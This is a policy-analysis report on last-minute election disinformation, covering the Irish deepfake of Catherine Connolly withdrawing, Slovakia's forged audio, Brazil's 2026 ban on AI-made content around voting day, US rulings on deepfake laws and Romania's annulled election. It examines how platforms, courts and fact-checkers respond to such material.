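The forger gets 20% whatever the date. Someone with a real charge ends at 80% by publishing two weeks before the vote but only 20% by waiting, so they have a strong reason to publish early. With these numbers, no forger publishes more than about 16 days before the vote, because exposure would be too likely.

The 20% is also what voters would believe about the candidate if nobody had published anything. In this version, a charge that appears at the very end should not change a sensible voter's belief. The charge could still be true, because some real material does turn up late. A month before the 2016 election, *The Washington Post* published a genuine recording of Donald Trump talking disparagingly about women, which it said it had obtained only hours earlier.

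The evidence for the model is suggestive. Gratton and colleagues looked at scandals involving American presidents who ran for re-election between 1977 and 2008, and found more of them as the vote approached. Holden (2020), in *Vital Signs*, adds that many late scandals should make each one less believable. But there were only a few scandals in any quarter, and reporters probably dig harder near an election, which would produce some bunching even if no scandals were forged.

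Cheaper fakes do not change the model's main result, which holds if forgers get their material earlier than honest accusers do. Faster fact-checking makes forgers publish fewer fakes and wait longer to publish them.

The model has no silence period, so scrutiny continues until the vote and a forger can escape it only by publishing at the very end, when hardly anyone will see the story. If journalists and candidates stop talking two days before the vote, a forger can escape much of the scrutiny and still have two days for the story to spread. The Slovak clip appeared about two hours after the file was created, so its makers may have intended it for the start of the moratorium. The Macron leak came out a few hours before the silence period, which gave the campaign time to reply, but too late for the files to reach many people outside Twitter.

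### Who keeps the silence

France and Slovakia had silence periods of about the same length, and the first denial took almost the same time in both countries. Much of the difference between the two cases was in who observed the silence.

| | France, 2017 | Slovakia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First public post | About four hours before the silence | Just after it began |
| First denial | 3 hours 57 minutes later | 3 hours 53 minutes later |
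| Accused candidate | Could not campaign after midnight | Under the moratorium from the start |
| Established media | Mostly held back the files' contents | Under the moratorium, though *Denník N* and AFP published denials |
| People spreading the material | Largely foreign and far-right accounts, which ignored the commission's request | Politicians at home, who ignored the moratorium |
| Winning margin | 32 points | 5 points |

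In France the pre-election silence mainly slowed the spread of the false signal. The broadcasters and newspapers that most voters relied on did not report the contents of the files, and many also warned readers about the timing of the release. The silence kept Macron from defending himself in person, but he had less need to because few voters were hearing the accusations from a source they trusted.

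In Slovakia the clip spread through Telegram channels, personal Facebook accounts and chain emails, so it did not depend on those outlets. A ban on election coverage had little force there, and two politicians, Harabin and Marček, posted the clip during the moratorium. In January 2024 a prosecutor refused Tódová's request for an investigation, finding no recognisable crime.

Despite the moratorium, the newspaper, the police and AFP all called the clip false within ten hours. The moratorium probably limited how widely broadcasters could repeat those denials and how strongly Šimečka could answer. How much difference this made is unknown, because the figures for the clip show how many people saw it but not how many of them later saw a denial.

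Foreign governments can ignore the pre-election silence. On the day the clip appeared, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of using bribery and intimidation to help Progressive Slovakia win. On Friday evening, Russian state television aired an interview in which Harabin suggested that the vote was rigged. According to IPI, the Slovak foreign ministry criticized the intelligence chief's statement on Monday, two days after the election.

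A rule can also target the material instead of campaigning, as Brazil's 2026 ban on AI-made content around voting day does. France has added a fast-track court procedure against false claims before elections, but Conerardy (2025) explains that judges apply it narrowly and would probably act only against plainly falsified material that a coordinated campaign had spread on a massive scale. In one case, a factor against issuing an order was that people had publicly disputed the message at once, so voters could form their own opinion. If a forgery appears after midnight on Friday, the candidate it targets may not be free to dispute it in public.

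## The fake withdrawal video in Ireland's 2025 election

Three days before Ireland's presidential election of Friday 24 October 2025, a fake video in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. The video lied about a public event, whereas the forged Slovak recording was of a private conversation that Michal Šimečka could deny but had no quick way to show had never taken place.

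In the video, an AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin reports that Connolly has withdrawn. A copy of Connolly announces it "with great regret", and a supporter calls out "No, Catherine". Then a copy of RTÉ's political correspondent says that Friday's election will not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, will become president automatically.

The video came from a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI. It spread on the evening of Tuesday 21 October, while Connolly was in the last television debate, according to RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*. Aidan O'Brien, who analyses deepfakes at the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) in Dublin, thought it was far better than any other fake of the campaign. Its makers had mixed genuine footage with AI footage, copied RTÉ's set and graphics, and pronounced the names correctly. O'Brien inferred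 that they knew Irish politics well.

### When the video came down

The Irish Times reported that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. It also reported that Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the account on Wednesday after another newspaper, the Irish Independent, contacted the company. Art O'Leary, the chief executive of Ireland's Electoral Commission, gives a different account in the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*. He says a colleague spotted the video late on Tuesday, the Commission reported it to Meta before midnight, and the account had gone by the time he got up at four in the morning.

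Both the newspaper and the Commission may have contacted Meta, but the times are harder to reconcile. If the video was up for almost 12 hours and had gone by four on Wednesday morning, somebody must have posted it by about four on Tuesday afternoon. But according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, O'Leary told a parliamentary committee that his staff "caught it within minutes of it appearing online". If they caught it late on Tuesday evening, it was up for perhaps six hours.

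The audience size is also uncertain. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reports more than 160,000 views on Facebook, over five times the Irish Times figure. The account carried several other election videos, so the larger number may be the total for all of them.

After the video was removed from Facebook, copies were still on YouTube on Wednesday morning, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. Some of the channel's other videos had been on YouTube for over a month before the company closed the channel. X left the Connolly video up and labelled it "manipulated media".

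### Nobody had the power to order a removal

On Wednesday Connolly said, "I am absolutely still a candidate for President of Ireland," and asked people to report the video instead of sharing it. Her campaign complained to the Electoral Commission and, according to RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation*, asked the platforms to keep data that might identify who made the video. Her own legal options were limited. Jane Bourke, a lawyer quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025), said that deepfake victims in Ireland have to rely on a patchwork of claims such as defamation, privacy and copyright.

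The Commission could only ask Meta to remove the video. It had a priority reporting channel to the company under a voluntary arrangement it had made with the platforms in 2024. A 2022 law would have given it stronger powers over online election disinformation, but the government had not brought that part into force. The Journal reports that the European Commission and a group of technology firms, including Google, Meta and TikTok, objected that the Irish law went further than EU rules. The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also contacted the platforms. Its chairman, Jeremy Godfrey, told the committee that the regulator's job was to judge whether the platforms had acted properly, not to request removals.

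International observers from ODIHR, the elections office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, published their final report, *Ireland, Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* (2026), nine months later. They found that concern about misinformation had peaked with the deepfakes just before the vote, and that the media regulator had no authority to provide remedies in real time. One of their priority recommendations was to give the Electoral Commission effective legal powers over online content during elections, in a form compatible with EU law.

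Connolly won with 63.4% of the valid first-preference votes, against 29.5% for Humphreys, a lead of 489,156 votes. If each of the 30,000 views had come from a different Connolly supporter who then stayed at home, the video would have reduced her lead by about 6%. Even losing 160,000 votes would have reduced it by only a third. A poll published the week before the vote had put her 18 points ahead.

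### A claim that expires on polling day

False claims about whether a candidate is standing, or when people can vote, leave less time for correction than a false scandal does. A scandal has to change a voter's opinion, which a correction can change back, but a false report of a withdrawal only has to keep the voter at home on polling day. Someone who is told that a Friday vote has moved to Saturday, and learns the truth on Saturday morning, has lost their vote.

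A false withdrawal claim also has to come late to work. If the video had appeared in early September, Connolly would have disproved it by campaigning the next day. Scrutiny is likely to expose such a claim within hours, so its forger has even more reason to publish close to the vote than the forgers in Gratton and colleagues' model. O'Leary expects sophisticated fakes in the last few days because little time remains to debunk them.

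A false claim that a candidate has withdrawn is easy to check. Connolly was debating on live television while the fake video of her withdrawal was on Facebook. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, found the video so realistic that he checked RTÉ and other news sites, which would have led with the story if it had been true. He then went back to the Facebook page and saw that the video was AI-generated. In Slovakia, fact-checkers spent six hours consulting audio experts, but nobody in Ireland needed to prove that the footage was fake, because Connolly herself could confirm that she was still running.

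Irish viewers also did not have to hurry. Someone who saw the video on Tuesday had until Friday to find out it was fake, and lost nothing by waiting. The danger would have been much greater on polling day. If the same video had appeared late on Friday afternoon, a removal that took six hours would have come after voting ended.

An earlier, real withdrawal may have made the fake one more believable. Jim Gavin, the candidate of the governing party Fianna Fáil, left the race on 5 October, too late to take his name off the ballot. But his exit also gave voters a reason to doubt the video, since the election was going ahead anyway. More than 103,000 people still voted for him. Another 213,738 ballots, 12.9% of the total, were invalid, some spoiled on purpose and others by mistake. ODIHR attributes the invalid ballots largely to his withdrawal.

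### How long a correction takes online

Connolly had a press office, a regulator and the country's newspapers to help correct the fake video. Most false posts are corrected more slowly. Chuai and colleagues put the median wait for a Community Note on X at about 18 hours, and later studies found similar or longer delays.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* covers 1.8 million notes written up to mid-2025. Published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, and only 11.5% of notes reached agreement. If somebody had posted the Connolly video on X at 9 p.m. on Tuesday, a note with the average delay would have appeared at about 2:40 p.m. on Friday, during the vote. Some very late notes raise the average, and a typical one would have arrived on Wednesday. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes the first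 note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict. Nearly 88% of those notes never receive a verdict.

Most of the delay in adding a Community Note comes after people have noticed a problem with the post, because writing a note and getting enough raters to agree on it takes much longer than replying. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), 99.3% of posts that later carried a note had a fact-checking reply within two hours, and a typical post had about 15 such replies by the time somebody wrote a note. But 79% of comparison posts that never attracted a note also had such a reply within two hours, so a single sceptical reply is weak evidence that a post is false.

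Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated how much spread a note prevents. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. Because nobody can observe how those posts would have spread without one, they compared each with a weighted combination of posts for which volunteers had proposed a note that never appeared. They chose the weights so that the combined history of views, likes, replies and reposts matched the noted post's history up to the moment of the note. They then measured the note's effect as the gap that opened over the next 48 hours.

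| | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The difference between the columns implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts, and about 59% of the views, happened before the note. That is why a 46.1% cut to the remaining reposts lowered the total by only 11.6%. Notes had the most effect when they came early, and they cut reposts more on posts with pictures or video and where the note's writer said the media had been altered. A label on a deepfake may therefore do better than these averages if it comes quickly.

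Researchers disagree about the total effect. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that Chuai and colleagues found a cut of about 60% in one analysis and no effect on engagement with misinformation in another. Both findings could be right if notes work well on the posts that get them but too few posts get one in time.

Counting shares also overstates how many people believe a fake, because some are passing it on as a fake. Murayama, Wakamiya and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the spread of fake news on Twitter*, treat the spread as two waves:

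posting rate = rate of the original story + rate of the news that it is false

In this model, the second wave starts at a correction time, when most users begin to realise that the story is untrue. When fitted to 25 false stories from 2011 and 2019, the model predicted later posts better than earlier models did. But it needs about 36 hours of data to estimate the correction time reliably, so it is more useful for studying a fake than for stopping one three days before a vote.

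### Do popular claims wait longer for a check?

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, argue that popularity delays checking because people assume someone else has already done it. They collected 865 threads from two Reddit forums about AI agents, posted between 1 January and 6 February 2026, and searched the comments for links and words such as "source" and "evidence". They compared the top quarter of threads by score with the rest. In one forum, r/moltbook, the first such comment took a median of 4.21 hours in popular threads and about 20 minutes in the others. In the other, more technical forum, the median was zero for both groups, though popular threads had more long delays.

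Those medians leave out every thread that nobody checked, and such threads were more common among the unpopular ones. If all the r/moltbook threads count, the gap nearly disappears:

| r/moltbook threads | Popular (112) | Others (336) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked within one hour | about 9% | about 12% |
| Checked within six hours | about 19% | about 14% |
| Checked at any time | 33% | 16% |

Popular threads were only slightly less likely to have had a check in the first hour, and by the sixth hour they were more likely to have had one. Quiet threads get their few comments early or not at all, while popular threads keep drawing comments, including requests for evidence. That alone could make the median delay longer for popular threads. The threshold for "popular" was also a score of only six, far below the popularity of a video with 30,000 views. The study is therefore weak evidence that popularity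 slows checking, though it is good evidence that most threads never get an explicit request for proof.

### What people remember after a correction

Even after a correction reaches people and they learn that a claim is false, they may go on using it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the paint to explain details of the fire. Fewer did so when the correction supplied another cause.

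This probably matters less for a false withdrawal than for a false scandal. A voter who hears that a bribery recording is forged may keep a vague suspicion of the candidate, and that can be enough to change a vote. After learning that Connolly hasn't withdrawn, a voter may still think her campaign is in trouble, but they know they can vote for her. "She was in last night's debate" also replaces the false story with a true one, as the second cause did in the warehouse experiment.

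In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed 2,683 people true and false headlines, with a "true" or "false" tag before, during or after each one. When the participants judged the headlines again a week later, tags shown after the headline had cut mistakes by about a quarter, while tags shown before or during it had cut them by less than a tenth. One possible reason is that people remember an answer better if they have first made a guess.

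That result doesn't mean a platform can take its time. In the experiment, "after" meant seconds later, and everybody who read the headline saw the tag. Many of the people who watched the Connolly video on Facebook on Tuesday may never have gone back to the page, and they wouldn't have learned from its removal that it was fake. They needed a denial from somewhere else, and Wednesday's news coverage probably helped them more than the removal did.

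### Deadlines and true posts

Platforms can be slow to act on removal requests, or not act at all. In the weeks around the election, EDMO Ireland reported 177 items to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) gives average response times of about six hours for TikTok, eight for Meta and 20 for LinkedIn, though many items stayed up for days. The platforms had promised to review the reports but had no duty to act on them.

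| Type of item | Reported | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation | 85 | 13 |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 |
| Incitement to violence | 2 | 2 |
| Illegal content, mainly photographs of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| Political advertising | 2 | 1 |

Platforms acted on about half of the reported items, but on only 30% once the ballot pictures are left out. Facebook and Instagram took no action on the AI-generated items that EDMO Ireland reported, although Meta had removed the Connolly video in response to the Commission or the newspaper. YouTube acted on eight of nine, and closed the channel that carried the Connolly video soon after the report. Six reports concerned an invented quotation from a High Court judge, and Meta left the posts up even though its own fact-checking partner in Ireland had debunked them.

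A legal deadline would replace this discretion with a duty. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, but it sets no deadline for acting on an election fake and does not regulate individual posts. Some other laws do set deadlines. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which the EU rules have since largely replaced, gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content after a complaint, and generally a week to remove other illegal content. An EU regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. These laws cover only illegal content, and a lie about a candidate's plans is not always illegal.

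The main objection to short deadlines is that platforms will delete true or lawful posts to be safe. A platform that has to decide at once will delete a post when:

(chance the post is illegal) × (penalty for leaving it up) > (chance it is lawful) × (cost of deleting it)

A platform usually loses very little by deleting a lawful post. If the penalty for leaving up an illegal one is 49 times that loss, the platform does best by deleting anything with more than a 2% chance of being illegal. With more time, it could investigate first. France's Constitutional Council struck down a 24-hour removal rule in June 2020 because it found that the rule would encourage platforms to remove lawful content.

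Jim Gavin did withdraw from the presidential race, on 5 October. A platform that deleted every post about a candidate withdrawing after a complaint would have hidden this real news from voters. But one call to the candidate or the Electoral Commission would have shown that Gavin had withdrawn and Connolly had not. A deadline of an hour or two is therefore easier to defend for claims about who is standing and when people can vote than for the judge's quotation or a secret recording, which a platform may need days to check.

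## Brazil's 2026 ban on AI-made content around voting day

Ireland's Electoral Commission could only ask Meta to take down the fake Connolly video, but Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE, from its Portuguese initials) can order a removal. The TSE runs national elections, writes the detailed campaign rules and punishes people who break them. On 2 March 2026 its seven judges voted unanimously for a new kind of silence period covering AI-made content about candidates and public figures.

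### The text of the ban

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids publishing, republishing or paying to promote new content that AI has produced or altered, if it uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. The ban covers posts even if they are unpaid or labelled as AI-made. It runs from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after. Polls normally close at 5 p.m. in Brasília, so for the first round, on Sunday 4 October, it lasted from 5 p.m. on Thursday to 5 p.m. on Monday. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, wrote that the aim was to exclude "unwanted surprises" at the most critical time.

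During the rest of the campaign, candidates may use AI if they label the content and name the technology. A separate rule from 2024 bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even when the person shown has agreed.

It is less clear whom the new ban binds, because the text does not say. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reported that the rules apply to candidates and parties. Justice Dias Toffoli described them more broadly in a July speech summarised by the TSE (2026). He called the ban a "technological silence" and said that judges could act without waiting for a complaint, and could punish companies and ordinary citizens who commission deepfakes. But the resolution protects opinions that identifiable voters post online, unless they attack a candidate's honour or image or spread facts known to be untrue. A voter who posts a labelled AI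 joke on the Friday before the vote therefore seems to fall under both the ban and this protection.

Private messages between individuals or within closed groups are exempt from the propaganda rules altogether.

Platforms must remove banned content at once, on their own initiative or on a judge's order, and share liability if they don't. Once the court has ordered a post removed, a platform that knows of the order must remove copies without waiting for a new order. That should shorten the delay in removing every copy after the first. A lawyer quoted in Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026) says campaigns can face fines, a right of reply for the victim and, in the worst cases, loss of the candidacy or the office won.

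### What a candidate can still say

The silence periods in France and Slovakia restricted campaigning in general, so they also limited how candidates could answer a late accusation. Brazil's ban applies only to AI-made content, so a candidate targeted by a fake on Thursday night can still reply with a real video, a speech or a leaflet.

Brazil also has ordinary restrictions that tighten as the vote approaches. *Eleições 2026* (Emerenciano, 2026) and *Hojé é o último dia para qualquer tipo de propaganda eleitoral* (Agência Brasil, 2026) describe the steps before the runoff on Sunday 25 October.

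| When | What stops |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 5 p.m. | New AI content using a candidate's or public figure's image, voice or words |
| Friday | Paid promotion of campaign posts online |
| End of Friday | Television advertising, debates and advertisements in printed newspapers |
| End of Saturday | Leaflets, loudspeakers, motorcades and all other campaigning |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | The AI ban itself |

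Brazil's election law makes it an offence to publish new campaign content online on voting day, though older posts may stay up. A candidate who posted a denial at noon on Sunday might therefore be breaking the law, so the candidate is nearly as restricted that day as Šimečka was in Slovakia.

The ban's timing is also flawed. Its start is counted back from the end of voting, so an extension changes the start time after the ban has already begun. Silva (2026), in *Nunes Marques garante que prorrogação não prejudicou votação*, reports that voting on 25 October went on longer than planned.

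### What counts as a deepfake

At its convention on 25 July, the Liberal Party showed a video of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, endorsing his son Flávio for president. The figure in the video said at the start that AI had made both its image and its voice. *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the avatar as a way around a ban on Bolsonaro's communications.

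The 2024 rule seemed to forbid the video, since it covered any synthetic audio or video of a living, dead or fictional person. But at the start of September the TSE narrowed the definition. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), AI content is now a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and the prohibition applies only to electoral propaganda. *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go* (Ribeiro, 2026) reports that the court then ruled that the campaign's most talked-about example, apparently the Bolsonaro avatar, was not a deepfake. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 pending cases, including some over invented endorsements and opinion polls.

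The 72-hour ban covers any AI-altered content that uses a candidate's image, realistic or not. An obvious cartoon that was lawful on Thursday morning could be unlawful by that evening.

### The two votes of October 2026

On the night of the first round, Nunes Marques, by then the court's president, said there had been no sign of foreign interference and that the plan agreed with the platforms had worked (Maia, 2026, *Nunes Marques diz que El Niño e abstenção são principais preocupações*). He had drafted the rule, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

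The runoff between President Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro produced much more litigation. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) counted a record 804 cases three days before the vote, and named deepfakes and the campaigns' WhatsApp channels as particular difficulties. Several orders came in the last days:

- On 21 October Nunes Marques granted the Lula campaign's request against posts with artificial content on 32 profiles, as Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026) reports.
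- By 23 October the court had given Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they were treating the two candidates. Agência Brasil's *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material* (2026) adds that it also ordered a human review of a video that had been taken off Instagram.
- By 24 October it had barred the congressman Nikolas Ferreira and the influencer Pablo Marçal from making false posts until the runoff. Morales (2026), in *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote*, gives the fine as 20,000 US dollars a post.

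The best evidence on speed comes from a case that Lula's coalition brought against Meta. The court gave the company 17 instructions to carry out before the end of the runoff, including taking down new synthetic content during the banned period and checking the labels on 1,204 posts. After the vote, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze found in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* that Meta had checked the posts but had not proved that it had repaired its labelling tool or switched off paid promotion. It had also failed to report within 48 hours on what it was doing. His opinion sets a fine of 7.5 million reais, based on three days at 500,000 and six at a million. He did not find proof that Meta had meant to favour either candidate.

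Nine days of fines is three times as long as the 72 hours before the polls close. A fine imposed after the 25 October runoff may make Meta act faster next time, but it could not help people who had already voted.

Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, counted 1,423 AI-made election posts between 16 August and the eve of the runoff, and 54% of them (about 770) had no label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). The duty to label applies only to propaganda, so some of these posts may not have needed one. The figures do not show how many posts appeared in the banned hours or how long they stayed up, so they do not establish whether the 72-hour rule worked.

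Some of the most popular videos fell outside the ban because they showed invented voters, who are neither candidates nor public figures. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Ferreira, 2026) found AI-made voters declaring their choice for president in videos with 7.4 million views. The dancing woman described in *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026) is also invented, but her videos show her beside Flávio Bolsonaro, so posting a new one during the ban would probably have broken it.

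People can also mislead voters without AI. In October a judge ordered the removal of posts that presented a video from another occasion as evidence of drug use at a pro-Lula rally, according to Agência Brasil's *TSE manda retirar post falso sobre uso de droga em ato pró-Lula* (2026). Because the caption was the false part, the AI ban would not have applied even on the eve of the vote.

### Objections in Brazil

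The most detailed criticism came within weeks of the rule's adoption, from the free-expression group Article 19 and two Brazilian research centres. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) presume that the court had in mind the 2025 Buenos Aires city election. Hours before that vote, an AI video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn. They support much of the resolution but doubt that the 72-hour ban adds anything, because the 2024 deepfake rule might already prohibit the same material all year. The September ruling narrowed the older rule, which largely removes that objection.

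Their worry about proof is more serious. If proving that content is synthetic would be too burdensome for a complainant, a judge may require whoever posted it to show how they used AI and that the information is true. A campaign could exploit this against a genuine recording. Somebody who filmed a candidate on a phone may have no technical record proving that AI was not involved, and somebody who reposted the clip is even less likely to have one. Boselli and colleagues add that automatic detectors make too many errors to serve as proof by themselves.

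Suppose people post 10,000 genuine videos of candidates and 200 synthetic ones during the ban, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. It would flag 180 fakes and 500 genuine videos, so if all of them were removed, nearly three quarters of the removals would be mistakes. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises when genuine videos greatly outnumber fakes.

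Platforms have reason to accept such mistakes because they share liability for what they leave up. Rechmann and Ramalho (2026), in *Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos*, make a similar criticism of a later court order, which they think could push companies to delete election content to look efficient. Macia (2026), in *Observadores da UERJ se dizem preocupados com atuação do TSE*, reports that election observers from Rio de Janeiro's state university also expressed concern about the court during the runoff. They asked for rigour in its decisions and equal treatment of candidates but did not cite particular episodes.

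### Mills v. Alabama

The classic case against election silence comes from the United States. On 6 November 1962, Birmingham, Alabama, voted on whether to change its form of government. James Mills, editor of the *Birmingham Post-Herald*, published an editorial that day urging people to vote for the change. Alabama prosecuted him under a law that made it a crime to solicit votes on election day.

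Alabama's highest court upheld the law as a reasonable protection against last-minute charges that nobody would have time to answer. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1966. It held mainly that no test of reasonableness could save a law that punished an editor for urging people to vote one way or the other. Justice Hugo Black added that the law also failed to provide the protection Alabama claimed. People could make any charge until midnight, and the law then made it a crime to reply to such charges on election day, "the only time they can be effectively answered".

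In Brazil, the objection extends beyond the right of reply. The ban takes effect when voters are paying most attention, and it covers political speech that deceives nobody, such as labelled satire. It also creates a new error that cannot be undone. If a platform deletes a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe on Friday because somebody alleges that it is AI-made, a court may restore it on Tuesday, after the vote. Gratton and colleagues' model assumes that scrutiny helps true charges, but under this rule scrutiny could remove a true charge until after the election.

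### American rulings on election deepfakes

American courts have long been suspicious of laws against political lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. The usual remedy for a false statement, according to the main opinion, is a true one. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates, partly because the law did not guarantee a ruling on a complaint before the election.

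Judges have applied the same reasoning to deepfakes. California passed two laws in September 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that imitated her voice. The first law banned deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote and allowed parody only with a label, in letters so large that it would not have fitted on his video's screen. Judge John Mendez suspended most of that law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down the second law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, but because a federal statute, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Early in 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's deepfake law too, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

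Minnesota's law, which carries criminal penalties, survived its first challenge in January 2025, but the judge did not decide whether it was constitutional. She held that Kohls's labelled parodies were unlikely to fall under it and that the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. X challenged the law in court that April.

### How far the narrower rule answers the objection

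Brazil's ban avoids the contradiction that Black found in Alabama's law, at least until Saturday night, because it restricts one way of making a charge and leaves every ordinary way of answering it. It also lasts four days, whereas California's ran for months. This matters because Mendez's reasoning relied on people being able to answer a deepfake with more speech, which is much harder in the last three days before a vote than months earlier.

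The ban would very probably still fail in an American court. A judge would ask why Brazil needs to prohibit labelled content when viewers can already see from the label what they are watching. The TSE could partly answer that copies can lose their labels as they spread, but that is a better argument for punishing whoever removes them. A ban limited to realistic, unlabelled imitations would stop most of what happened to Connolly and Šimečka and leave satire alone, though judges would still have to decide within hours whether a recording was real.

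Voting day is harder to defend. On Sunday, the AI ban and the ordinary ban on new campaign posts both apply. A forger abroad can ignore them, but the candidate must obey them, so someone else has to answer the fake, perhaps a newspaper or the TSE itself.

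## Romania's annulled election of 2024

In the French, Slovak, Irish and Brazilian elections, the result stood once people had voted. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election because of a covert online campaign for one of the candidates. More than nine million people had already voted in the first round. The court had no way to pick out the votes that the campaign had influenced, so it cancelled them all.

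### From the first round to the rerun

The first round was on Sunday 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first with 22.9%, which surprised pollsters and the media. Elena Lasconi, of a centre-right opposition party, came second with 19.2%. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the runoff by 2,740 votes. European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) and Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) give the dates of what followed:

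- **27 November.** Two candidates ask the Constitutional Court to annul the first round, alleging breaches of campaign finance rules and deception of voters.
- **28 November.** The court orders a recount. On the same day the country's top security council announces that it has evidence of cyber-attacks aimed at the election, and that TikTok has given one candidate massive exposure without labelling his videos as a candidate's.
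- **2 December.** The court confirms the result and clears the runoff for 8 December.
- **4 December.** President Klaus Iohannis declassifies the intelligence notes that the council discussed on 28 November.
- **6 December.** The court, acting on its own initiative, unanimously annuls the whole election. Romanians abroad are already voting in the runoff, and the ruling cancels their votes too.

Romania reran the whole election, with new candidacies and a new campaign. Election officials rejected Georgescu's candidacy. George Simion, the leader of the nationalist party AUR, had come fourth in November but won the new first round on 4 May 2025. He lost the runoff on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, an independent who had not stood in 2024, by 46.4% to 53.6%.

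### What the court found

The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) is ten pages long and does not mention Georgescu by name. The judges found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that exploited social media algorithms, and that material promoting him lacked the marks Romanian law requires on election advertising. He had also reported a campaign budget of 0 lei, which the judges said contradicted both the intelligence notes and the common knowledge that campaigns cost money.

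The false signal was therefore about who was speaking and who had paid. Without the marks required by law, a paid video looks like an ordinary user's opinion. A fact-checker could have checked every such video and found nothing untrue. The ruling mentions artificial intelligence several times, but it does not identify a forged recording, a synthetic image or any particular false claim.

The law also focused the dispute on campaign spending and the labelling of political messages. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, finds it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election, because freedom of expression protects most political statements. A serious breach of spending or transparency rules, which also apply online, can justify annulment. But the Commission warns that success on social media is not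 in itself a breach. Judges must decide whether support from other people broke any rule, which is difficult when users make the content.

The judges annulled the election on thin evidence, relying on notes from four state agencies and Georgescu's own declaration of his budget. They gave no figure for how many people saw the promotion, what it cost or how many votes it changed. They argued that one candidate's extra exposure had cut the others' exposure in direct proportion, but offered no measurements. The Polish institute PISM (2024) reports roughly 85,000 cyber-attacks, none of them successful.

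### Could the campaign have changed the result?

Georgescu finished about 351,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. If, without the covert promotion, one in six of Georgescu's voters had stayed at home, he would have missed the runoff. Lasconi beat Ciolacu for second place by only 2,740 votes, so a much smaller effect could have changed Georgescu's opponent. The campaign therefore quite plausibly affected who reached the runoff.

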